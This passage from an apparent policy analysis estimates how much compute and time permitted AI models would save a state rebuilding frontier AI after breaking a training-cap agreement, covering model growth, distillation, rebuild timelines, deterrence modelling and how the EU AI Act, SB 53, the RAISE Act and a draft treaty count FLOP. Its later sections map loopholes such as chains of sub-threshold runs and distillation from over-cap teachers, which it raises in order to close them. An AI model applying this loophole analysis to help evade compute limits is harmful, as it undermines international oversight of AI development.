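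That is still about 40 times the compute used to train the seed. A saving this large is possible because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small advantage that lasts to the end of a run saves a lot of compute. In the experiment with 1.1 billion parameters, the grown model matched the ordinary model's final loss with a third less compute. When both used the same compute, its loss was only 2.4% lower (2.151 against 2.204).

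The researchers don't know why stacking gives such an advantage. The seed needs some training, because stacking untrained layers did no better than ordinary training. But it needs surprisingly little, since a seed trained on 1 billion tokens gave a clear speed-up.

The researchers trained the seed at the start of the run, so a state that had deleted every model it owned could do the same and get nearly the whole saving. Growing a model is a better way to train that anybody can use, and having a permitted model only spares the state from training the seed.

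Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Judging by the number of weights in their layers, training BERT-Small in full took roughly 12% as much compute as training BERT-Base from scratch, and starting from it saved 44.7% of BERT-Base's training compute. When they stopped training BERT-Small after less than a quarter of the steps, it took about 3% and saved 35.2%. After subtracting the compute used to train the small model, both save about a third. A state that already had the fully trained small model would save about 12 percentage points more than one that had to train its own.

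### What a permitted model's compute is worth

Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, and the rebuilding state plans a run of 5 × 10^26. A permitted model trained at the cap holds:

10^24 / (5 × 10^26) = 0.002, or 0.2%

of the compute the new run needs. On 100,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier, that is about 7 hours out of 145 days. An exempt model such as gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would hold 1%. A permitted model distilled from a larger one might be worth more than its own FLOP. Even with the tenfold allowance that Pistillo and Villalobos recommend for models that reuse a teacher, the share would rise only from 0.2% to 2%.

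Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) makes the general case that reusing old models helps little. It assumes that an old model can contribute at most the compute behind it:

Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

Cₙ is the compute of run n. Aₙ is the compute that a run from scratch would need to do equally well, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old model's value that carries over. When the report appeared, the compute of the largest runs was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If developers reused each year's model in full, the benefit would add up to:

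1 + 1/4.2 + 1/4.2² + … = 1.31

Years of perfect reuse would be equivalent to 31% more compute. With improvements in training methods included, effective compute grew about 10.5-fold a year, and the benefit drops to about 10%. Reuse helps substantially only when budgets grow slowly. If spending stayed flat and only chips improved, by about 1.3-fold a year, reuse would be equivalent to 4.1 times as much compute.

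In the stacking results, a seed model saved far more compute than its own training used, which contradicts Epoch AI's assumption that the two amounts are roughly equal. The results do not contradict Epoch AI's conclusion about old models, because a developer can train a new seed with very little compute. Having an old model therefore saves only roughly the compute used to train it.

Reusing weights is worthwhile when training runs grow slowly, as they would under a cap. A state could train a model at the limit, start the next run from its weights, and repeat. If everything carried over, ten runs of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of 10^25. If 90% carried over each time, the total could never exceed 10^25, however long the chain, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. That would be 2% of the planned run, or 10% of a smaller one of 10^26.

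Old weights also lose value as methods improve. Even at a threefold gain per year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites, a model trained two years before the breach would be worth a ninth of the FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI adds that reusing weights ties the new model to the old one's design, so it may not benefit fully from newer methods. Under its assumptions for weight reuse and 10.5-fold annual growth, a developer who repeatedly built on old weights would need to capture about 90% of each improvement to match a fresh start. At 70%, the result would be worth about 23% less compute than training from scratch. A state that broke the agreement after a few years of active research might decide not to use its permitted models' weights.

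### Growing a model twentyfold

These savings may not carry over to a rebuild, because a permitted model would have to grow much more than the models in most of the experiments. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP suits a dense model of about 90 billion parameters, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP suits one of about 2 trillion, which is 22 times as large.

In the stacking experiments, the best growth factor was between 2 and 4. A 2-layer seed grown 16-fold still beat ordinary training, but a single-layer seed did worse than training from scratch. Stacking only makes a model deeper, while frontier models are also wider. When the same researchers widened their seeds, training was 0.7% to 17.9% slower than from scratch, depending on the method. The methods they tried included their own version of the learned mapping. Wang and colleagues had saved 41.6% by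 widening alone, but on a much smaller BERT model.

*52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant attempt. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the state-owned company China Telecom grew a model called Tele-FLM about twentyfold in two steps. They multiplied the outputs of the new parts by a number that rose gradually from 0 to 1, so that at first the enlarged model computed the same function as the smaller one. For each new layer, they copied an existing one that changed its input very little.

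| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 billion | 2,003 billion | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 102 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1,084 billion | 15.7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 |

After the team enlarged the model from 102 billion to over a trillion parameters, it recovered what it had learned at the previous size. Its loss fell faster after each enlargement. But the team could not afford to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch for comparison, or to test the enlarged one fully. The result shows that growing a model to this size is possible, but not how much it saves over training from scratch.

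The last stage was also very short. By the rule of thumb, a trillion-parameter model would need about 22 trillion tokens, and Tele-FLM got less than a thousandth of that at full size. Nearly all its training took place at the smaller sizes. The three stages together used about 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The model would exceed almost any cap on parameters but comply with their cap on FLOP, and its FLOP total is probably the better guide to its capability.

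Another reason to doubt that model growth produces large savings is that few developers report using it. The method long predates the current AI boom, and companies that spend heavily on training have good reason to cut the bill by a third. Yet *Stacking Your Transformers* found only one large language model whose developers had reported using growth to speed up training, and they also had no from-scratch model to compare it with. Companies may use the method without saying so, but its rarity in published recipes suggests that it is hard to make it worthwhile at full scale.

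In the largest experiment with a proper comparison, training the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 40,000 times less than a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The advantage may also fade over long runs. In a test of a 410-million-parameter model, the speed-up fell from 53% after 400 billion tokens to 31% after 700 billion. From a curve fitted to the results, the researchers expect some benefit to remain even after 8 trillion tokens. That test ran far longer, relative to the model's size, than a frontier run would, so the fading is less of a worry than the lack of tests at frontier scale.

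### Reusing trained agents in reinforcement learning

The savings are much larger in reinforcement learning. An untrained model, or agent, rarely succeeds, so it learns little from its scores at first. A method called kickstarting helps a new agent through this stage by training it on an older agent's behaviour as well as its own scores. The new agent can later surpass the older one. The method copies no weights, so the two agents can have different designs.

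In the original experiment, which Pistillo and Villalobos cite, a new agent with several specialist teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, then beat that agent's final performance by 42.2%. The step count excludes the compute used to train the teachers. For a permitted model, that compute has already been used, but several specialist teachers would be harder to obtain.

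Pistillo and Villalobos also cite work on "reincarnating" reinforcement learning, a broader term for reusing earlier agents to train new ones. Reuse cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, and the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of 2 to 5. A rebuilder would want to surpass its permitted models by a wide margin, so the lower range is the relevant one, and the factor would probably keep shrinking as the new model's lead grew.

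Even the lower range applies only to the reinforcement learning stage. If that stage took a quarter of a rebuild's compute, cutting its compute by a factor of 2 to 5 would save between 12.5% and 20% of the total. These experiments also compared agents that had a teacher with agents that started from nothing, so the agents had far more to gain from a teacher than a large language model would. A rebuilder's model would already have been through pretraining and could solve many problems before reinforcement learning began.

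## How much time permitted models would save in a rebuild

A compute saving shortens only the training run. A rebuilding state also has to get chips, prepare data, test its training recipe and finish the model after pretraining, so its rebuild time is a sum:

rebuild time = chips + data + experiments + pretraining run + post-training

| Term | What takes the time | What permitted models could do |
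|---|---|---|
| Chips | Recovering, buying, installing and powering hardware | Nothing |
| Data | Filtering, rewriting and generating text | Most of the work, partly before the breach |
| Experiments | Testing the recipe in small runs, then larger ones | Help with research, by an uncertain amount |
| Pretraining run | Computing the FLOP | Remove at most about 90% |
| Post-training | Making examples, then reinforcement learning | Act as a teacher, perhaps shortening the reinforcement learning several-fold |

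Even if a permitted model cut the other four terms to zero, a state could not finish rebuilding before it had its chips. Finke reports that data centres take four to 12 months to build, but those times apply to a world that still makes plenty of chips. If an agreement scrapped existing chips and the industry that produces them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure.

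The stages of a rebuild can also overlap, which means permitted models save less time. A state waiting four months for a data centre could prepare its data and run small experiments on the chips it already has. If it could finish that work during the wait anyway, using permitted models to do it faster would not shorten the rebuild.

### The training run

The largest training run with a published estimate is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Newer models may have used more, since developers rarely publish their FLOP counts. The times below would be proportionally longer for a larger run.

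Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP a second. If 100,000 of them sustain 40% of that speed, they deliver:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP a second

At that rate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 146 days. The table shows how the time changes with the number of chips and the compute saving. The 20% and 76% savings are the ends of the range that Pistillo and Villalobos collected for model growth, and the 90% saving corresponds to the tenfold allowance they recommend for models that reuse a teacher.

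| H100 chips | No saving | 20% saved | 76% saved | 90% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 years | 2,000 years | 600 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 32 years | 9.6 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3.2 years | 351 days | 146 days |
| 30,000 | 488 days | 390 days | 117 days | 49 days |
| 100,000 | 146 days | 117 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 700,000 | 21 days | 17 days | 5 days | 2 days |

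Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to sixteen chips outside monitored sites. The bottom row matches Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The 40% is an assumption, and other estimates fall on both sides of it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would be 102 days on 100,000 chips, though it warns that xAI's public statements are vague. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese companies get only 15% to 35% of peak speed during pretraining, which would stretch the run to between 167 and 390 days.

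The 90% column is an upper bound. Epoch AI doubted that distillation saves as much as tenfold even for companies whose teacher was stronger than their own models, and a rebuilding state would have no such teacher. It would have to use the remaining 5 × 10^25 FLOP to bring the new model from its teacher's level to the frontier. Combining techniques probably wouldn't save 90% either. Model growth and distillation both save compute mainly by getting the new model to a smaller model's level faster, so their savings would partly overlap.

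Even the smaller savings overstate what a state gains by keeping permitted models, because model growth works almost as well from a seed trained at the start of the run. In a 146-day run shortened by a third, training that seed would take little more than a day. More generally, a state with plenty of chips can quickly replace any model it could have trained from scratch under a cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes only 3 days even on 10,000 chips, and a month on 1,000.

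A permitted model could save substantial time only if the state couldn't retrain it with little compute. Examples include compressed versions of the state's deleted frontier models and large open models that the agreement exempts. These would help mostly as teachers for distillation and by generating synthetic training data.

A permitted model could save more time in post-training than that stage's share of the FLOP suggests. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% of peak speed in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Suppose post-training takes a quarter as many FLOP as pretraining but runs at 10% of peak instead of 40%. It would then take as long as pretraining, 146 days on 100,000 chips. A teacher that made it two to five times shorter, as reused agents did in reinforcement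 learning experiments, would save 73 to 117 days, though that speedup is a generous assumption for a language model.

### Adding up the terms

To show how much of the whole rebuild a saving could remove, the table gives the total in days for a state that trains on 100,000 chips. It assumes that data takes a week, experiments take 90 days and post-training takes 60 days. The last two figures are guesses, and the total ignores overlap between stages.

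| Saving on the pretraining run | Chips already installed | Four months to get chips | Twelve months to get chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 425 | 668 |
| 20% | 274 | 396 | 639 |
| 76% | 192 | 314 | 557 |
| 90% | 172 | 294 | 537 |

The tenfold saving in compute shortens the rebuild by 131 days, a little over four months. That is 43% of the rebuild if the chips are in place and 20% if they take a year to obtain. A 20% saving in compute would shorten it by one month. These are the most that permitted models could take off the pretraining run with this number of chips, and a state with more chips would save fewer days.

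A state with very few chips could not finish a rebuild even with these savings. With 16 chips, they would only cut the time from 2,500 years to 250. With 1,000 chips, a single run would take at least four years, which would give rivals time to discover the project or overtake it.

### The range in which savings could decide a race

Between these extremes, a saving can turn an impractical run into a practical one. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can finish with a better model. The uncertainty range is 6 to 14 months, and an agreement that slowed research would make longer runs more worthwhile. A state racing a rival, however, would want to finish well within nine months.

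The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run takes about 14.6 million chip-days, so finishing it in nine months requires:

14.6 million / 274 days = about 53,000 chips

A 20% saving would reduce the number of chips needed to 43,000, a 76% saving to 13,000, and a 90% saving to 5,300. Permitted models could therefore make the difference in whether a state finishes in time if it has roughly 5,000 to 53,000 chips, though the bottom of that range requires an implausible tenfold saving. Better algorithms would lower the whole range. If research kept cutting the necessary FLOP threefold a year, the range would be about 600 to 6,000 chips after two years.

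Savings could also change the order in which two rivals finish. Suppose state A has 100,000 chips and state B has 30,000. Without a saving, their runs take 146 and 488 days. B starts in secret, and A discovers this after 90 days and immediately begins its own run. If both save the same fraction s, B finishes first when:

(1 − s) × 488 < 90 + (1 − s) × 146

B finishes first when s is above about 74%. With no saving, A finishes on day 236 and B on day 488. With 76% saved, A finishes on day 125 and B on day 117. If both states used the same techniques, a clear win for A would therefore become a narrow win for B, because B's head start matters more when the run is shorter. With a head start of only 30 days, the saving would have to exceed 91% for B to finish first.

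If only B has good permitted models, a saving of s lets it match a rival with 1 / (1 − s) times as many chips. A 20% saving offsets a rival's 25% advantage in chips, and a 76% saving offsets a fourfold advantage. With the 76% saving, B's 30,000 chips could finish the run in 117 days, ahead of A's 146, without a head start.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before a developer trains a frontier model, it tests new methods and data mixtures and does smaller trial runs to reduce the risk of the final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much compute this takes at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. At all three, the final runs of released models used a minority of development compute.

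| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Time for everything else, if the final run takes 146 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 3.8 years |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 2.9 years |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 1.4 years |

The last column assumes that a rebuilding state would repeat all the other work on the same chips, one job after another. At OpenAI's ratio, a 90% saving on the final run would then shorten the total by only 9%.

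The column exaggerates the experiments term in several ways. The shares measure money, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller. The spending also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, and it covers several released models per company. For MiniMax, the share depends heavily on a guess about its video model Hailuo 02, and would be about 12% without that model. Still, *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use* reports a similar pattern for a family of open models, with 82% of the chip-hours going to development.

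The more important question is how much of this work a rebuilder could skip. A state that had trained a frontier model before the cap would know which experiments had succeeded. If it had kept the training code and logs, it could repeat its old recipe and skip most of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for a similar effect among companies that trail the frontier, which should be able to learn from the leaders and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share for final runs is close to OpenAI's. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Epoch AI takes the low shares for final runs to mean that copying the leaders has not removed the need for experiments.

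A known recipe is also no longer a tested one once a state changes it to use its permitted models. No published comparison shows how much growing a model twentyfold saves at frontier scale, so the state would need trial runs first. A month of trials would cancel out a 20% saving on 100,000 chips. If the agreement allowed such research, the state could run the small trials while the cap was in force, but the large ones would have to wait until after the breach.

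Skipping the trials is risky. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, considers experiments essential before a long, expensive pretraining run. Compute alone doesn't guarantee capability, as Grok 4 illustrates. According to Transformer, it had more pretraining data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some observers suspect that it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. By contrast, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its total development, including experiments.

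Practice with large runs also matters. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a laboratory that stops scaling up and later resumes would jump to where it would have been or continue at its old pace. It predicts something in between but leaves open where. One reason not to expect a full jump is that developers learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better after one of 10^27 the year before. The need for practice is a smaller obstacle for a state returning to a scale it has already reached than for one reaching it for the first time. A newcomer could do practice runs of 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days on 100,000 chips, but working out what went wrong in each would probably take longer than the runs.

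### Permitted models as research assistants

A permitted model could shorten the experiments term by writing code, finding bugs, analysing results and suggesting what to try next. For this it would only need to make researchers faster, whereas to teach a larger model it must exceed its own level.

The strongest evidence from 2026 that AI can do this is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. Other fields show signs of the same change. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints on a large research archive that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code for *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI agreements, and then checked the output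 himself.

Other evidence from the same year suggests that AI helps less. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Epoch AI judged in April that AI's benefit to the companies' own research was perhaps "noticeable but not game-changing", although it expected that to change within a few years. Mathematics also makes AI look more useful than it would be in a rebuild, because a mathematician can test an idea without chips, while a training experiment has to be run on them.

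That last difference limits how far any assistant could shorten the experiments term. Suppose researchers spend half of the 90 days assumed above thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for runs to finish. An assistant that doubled the researchers' speed would cut the first 45 days to 22.5, and the whole term to about 68. An assistant of unlimited speed would still leave the 45 days of waiting, unless it also chose better experiments and so needed fewer runs. Gan's model has a similar limit, because quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress.

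The evidence also comes from frontier models, which a cap would remove. How far a permitted model trails them depends on its age and size. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. If that held for research work, a small permitted model would help about as much as a frontier model had a year earlier, when, by METR's estimate, Anthropic was working at half its later pace. It might help less, because small models retain less of a teacher model's broad knowledge than of its narrow skills.

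However, a state could also use permitted models throughout a long cap to improve its training recipe, as far as the agreement allowed such research. If the recipe improved threefold a year, each year would cut the FLOP needed for the eventual run by two thirds. That is about as much as the most optimistic estimate for model growth, and far more than the weights could contribute. If permitted models matter much to a rebuild, it may be mainly because of the research they speed up during the cap.

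### Rivals with equal or unequal models

Epoch AI points out that a technique that helps two companies equally doesn't close a gap in compute between them, so a tenfold gap stays tenfold. If two states had equal permitted models, the ratio between their training times would likewise stay the same, but both times would be shorter, and an agreement depends on how much time each state has to react.

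Gan's study models this time to react. Two countries pause at the frontier, and each may secretly advance. Monitoring finds a secret programme at a certain average rate per month, and the other country can answer if the finding comes within its response window, the time before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Deterrence requires:

monitoring rate ≥ ξ / response window

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that its rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. This gives:

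ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

With a window of 12 months, monitoring must find cheating at a rate of 0.032 a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching it in time. The expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from restraint. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Because monitoring costs money, the countries would rather race if the window is too short, which in the example means below 6.9 months.

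The rebuild times above can be used for this window if each state needs about as much time to respond as its rival's breakout gives it. For a state that already has 100,000 chips, the 303-day total is about 10 months, long enough for Gan's agreement to hold. A 20% saving leaves 9 months. A 76% saving leaves 6.3 months and a 90% saving leaves 5.7, so the agreement fails in both cases. If the state first needed four months to get chips, even the 90% saving would leave 9.7 months. The exact point at which the agreement fails is unreliable, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration and the 90 and 60 days in the total are guesses. But the calculation shows how a few months could affect whether an agreement holds, even when neither side gains an advantage over the other.

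Growth in chips could shorten the window much more. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause, because the agreement stops capability research but not the construction of data centres. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 after two, and the agreement stops being worthwhile to both countries at month 18.9. At the same rate of growth, a state that began with 100,000 chips would have the equivalent of 1.6 million two years later. It would finish the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 9 days, so permitted models could save little time.

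Deleting the largest models could also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the window. In Gan's main example the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading out from the leader, and this source dries up as it gets closer. A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If both countries kept equally good permitted models and had no better ones, neither would have a lead to protect, and a cheater would be ahead as soon as it started. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If it is the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first Δ months, the window at month d of the pause is:

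window = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12))

If a 12-month lead is decisive, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two, and the agreement holds for 12.4 months. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never holds at that monitoring cost.

Unequal permitted models would also give one state an advantage in a race to rebuild. One state might have compressed its best model shortly before the cap, while the other had only open models. If the first saved 76% of the run and the second 20%, with 100,000 chips each, they would finish in 35 and 117 days. The second state would need 3.3 times as many chips to finish at the same time as the first. The 82-day gap is shorter than the American lead of around seven months that Finke reports, but it would be enough to decide a race in which neither state started with a lead.

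The state with the weaker models would also have less time to respond to a breakout by the stronger side, so it would want monitoring strict enough to catch one quickly. In Gan's game, both countries pay for the same monitoring, and its rate has to be high enough to deter whichever country is harder to deter. An agreement that allowed one side much better models would therefore cost both sides more to monitor, and the weaker side could reasonably refuse to sign it.

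## What different caps count, and which routes each leaves open

The strength of each side's permitted models depends on what the cap counts. Two states could agree to a limit of 10^24 FLOP and still disagree about whether a model is lawful, because one counts all the training runs behind it and the other counts only the last. They could also disagree about whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts toward its student's total.

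### Six rules

Most of the rules limit sums of the same quantities. For any model, let R₁, R₂ and so on be the FLOP of each training run that shaped its weights, including runs on a smaller model whose weights it inherited. Let G be the FLOP that other models used to produce its training data, and T the FLOP that trained those other models. F is the agreed limit.

- A parameter cap limits the number of weights in the model, counting either all that it stores or only those it uses for each token.
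- A FLOP cap per run requires each of R₁, R₂ and so on to be at most F by itself.
- A cumulative cap that includes synthetic data requires R₁ + R₂ + … + G to be at most F.
- A lineage rule requires R₁ + R₂ + … + G + T to be at most F. T includes the teachers' own teachers, and each model counts once.
- A lower threshold for reused models requires R₁ + R₂ + … to be at most F / k, where k is the saving that the drafters assume. Here k is 10 for a student and 2 for a grown model, and 1 for everything else.
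- A capability test requires the model to score below an agreed level on agreed tests, however its developers trained it.

The parameter cap and the FLOP cap per run are size caps. Applying the other caps requires some knowledge of how a model was made or what it can do.

### Four models that test the rules

Suppose F is 10^24 FLOP and the parameter cap is 100 billion stored parameters.

- The small student is DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student of R1. If Alibaba pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens, that took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and needed about 3 × 10^20 to write the student's lessons.
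- The continued model has 90 billion parameters. Its developer trains it with 10^24 FLOP, starts another run of the same size from the resulting weights, and goes on until there have been ten runs.
- The model trained on synthetic text stores 300 billion parameters, uses 10 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A permitted model with 7 billion parameters wrote 10 trillion of those tokens with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, after taking 6.3 × 10^23 to train.
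- The grown model starts with 90 billion parameters and 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Its developer enlarges it to 360 billion parameters and trains it with another 9 × 10^23.

The last three are invented, with numbers close to the limit so that the rules give different answers.

| Rule | Small student of an over-cap teacher | Ten under-cap runs, each continuing the last | Large model trained on an under-cap teacher's text | Model grown from an under-cap one |
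|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter cap | Permitted, at 14 billion | Permitted, since it stays at 90 billion | Prohibited at 300 billion stored, permitted if only the 10 billion used per token count | Prohibited, at 360 billion |
| FLOP cap per run | Permitted, at 8.4 × 10^23 | Permitted, since no run exceeds the limit | Permitted, at 9 × 10^23 | Permitted, since each run takes 9 × 10^23 |
| Cumulative cap with synthetic data | Permitted, since R1's answers add almost nothing | Prohibited, at 10^25 | Prohibited, at 1.04 × 10^24 | Prohibited, at 1.8 × 10^24 |
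| Lineage rule | Prohibited, since R1's training adds 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited, at 10^25 | Prohibited, at 1.67 × 10^24 | Prohibited, at 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Lower threshold for reused models | Prohibited, since its limit is 10^23 | Prohibited, but only because this version adds up the runs | Prohibited, since its limit is 10^23 | Prohibited, since its limit is 5 × 10^23 |
| Capability test | Depends on its score | Permitted until a run takes it over the line | Depends on its score | Permitted just after enlargement, perhaps not after more training |

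The parameter cap is a poor way to identify the most capable models. It permits the student, which scores within about 10 points of R1 in contest mathematics, but would prohibit Tele-FLM, the trillion-parameter model grown with less than 10^24 FLOP.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data works when a developer generates pretraining text in bulk, but it does little to limit training on a small set of valuable answers. Generating R1's answers took about 1/2,600 as much compute as the student's own training, so including it barely changes the cumulative total. Training R1 took far more compute, and only the lineage rule counts it.

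The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP prohibits all four models without anyone having to know the teacher's FLOP, but only if it covers the student's pretraining as well as the distillation run. DeepSeek's distillation run for the 14-billion-parameter student took only about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the student would easily pass if the threshold applied to that run alone. Even with pretraining included, the threshold would admit the 1.5-billion-parameter student, at about 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same assumption about its pretraining. This is tolerable because that student kept little of R1's ability.

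The four routes differ a lot in importance for a rebuild. A state with plenty of chips could quickly repeat all the training behind the last three models, but not the training of a deleted frontier model. A rule about lineage is therefore useful mainly for students of over-cap teachers. It would have to cover students that already existed when the cap took effect, since companies would have made the best ones before then.

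### What existing laws count

No law currently caps training. Several laws impose duties, such as evaluations and incident reports, on developers whose models exceed a FLOP threshold, so their drafters had to decide what counts toward it. The table applies the counting rules of three laws and one draft agreement to the four models, with the same limit throughout.

| Text | Small student | Continued runs | Synthetic text | Grown model |
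|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Leaves out the teacher's training | Adds up the runs | Counts the generation | Probably adds the two runs |
| California's SB 53 | Leaves out the teacher's training | Adds up the runs | Does not mention it | Probably adds the two runs |
| New York's RAISE Act, distillation clause as passed in June 2025 | Covers it if the teacher is over the line and the student cost enough | Clause does not apply | Clause does not apply | Clause does not apply |
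| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Leaves out the teacher's training | Limits each run separately | Leaves out the generation | Limits each run separately |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, in the act's explanatory preamble, counts activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the EU would probably add a grown model's FLOP to those of the smaller model it came from, but that the act does not address distillation from a teacher. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing a systemic risk based on benchmarks or by its own decision, so the act combines a cumulative count with a form of capability test.

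The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two lower thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A developer who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the FLOP that trained the original. DeepSeek's distillation run used about 0.04% of the FLOP used to pretrain the 14-billion-parameter student, so a rule of this kind would not cover the step that gave the student its reasoning skill.

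California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. This improves on SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos found that SB 1047 would apparently have counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already over the threshold, so a developer could have started with a model trained with 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it without limit.

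The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to any model that a developer made by distilling one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The governor signed the act that December subject to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may have changed.

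Such a clause is hard to write. The New York version, with its $5 million floor, would have missed R1's 14-billion-parameter student even if R1 itself had been over the threshold. All of the student's training, including pretraining, would cost about $1.2 million, assuming H100 chips cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed.

### Successive runs in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Developers must report runs above 10^22 in advance and get them approved. A run's total is the higher of its actual operations and their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, to keep developers from lowering the total by using less precise arithmetic.

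The draft has no clause that adds successive runs together. Its limits apply to "any training run", which it defines as a computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. The definition doesn't settle whether ten runs on the same weights could count as one process. It does exclude a teacher model that only generates data, because generating text doesn't change any parameters.

The 10^23 limit on post-training might partly restrict continued training. The draft defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, so on a literal reading every continuation has to stay below 10^23. A developer would then need ten further runs to double the compute behind a model trained at the 10^24 limit. According to the draft's notes, however, the 10^23 limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. If it applies only to them, each continuation could use the full 10^24.

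Inspectors could still stop a series of runs. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who can see all the training code and data and can refuse. The coalition's technical body can also pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. *Article IV*, another version of the same treaty text published by If Anyone Builds It, has the same numbers and also applies them per run. But it treats 30 days of silence as approval unless the authority asks for more time, so a series would continue by default.

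Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and a hundred runs just under that threshold would add up to about the 10^24 limit. They would take about two years on the sixteen chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites, so the chip limit partly covers this gap in the FLOP rule. The chip limit does not help with distillation, because distillation needs so little compute. A 32-billion-parameter student could train on about 52 billion tokens of a teacher's answers before reaching 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek used 4.3 billion.

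Both gaps would be easy to close in the text of the draft. It could apply its limits to the total FLOP used to produce a model's weights instead of to each run, and require a report whenever a developer trains a model on the outputs of a model above the limit, whatever the size of the run. The draft already has a list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and its definition of techniques includes data generation, so the technical body could restrict the use of over-cap teachers in those runs without amending the treaty.

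### Thresholds in other proposals

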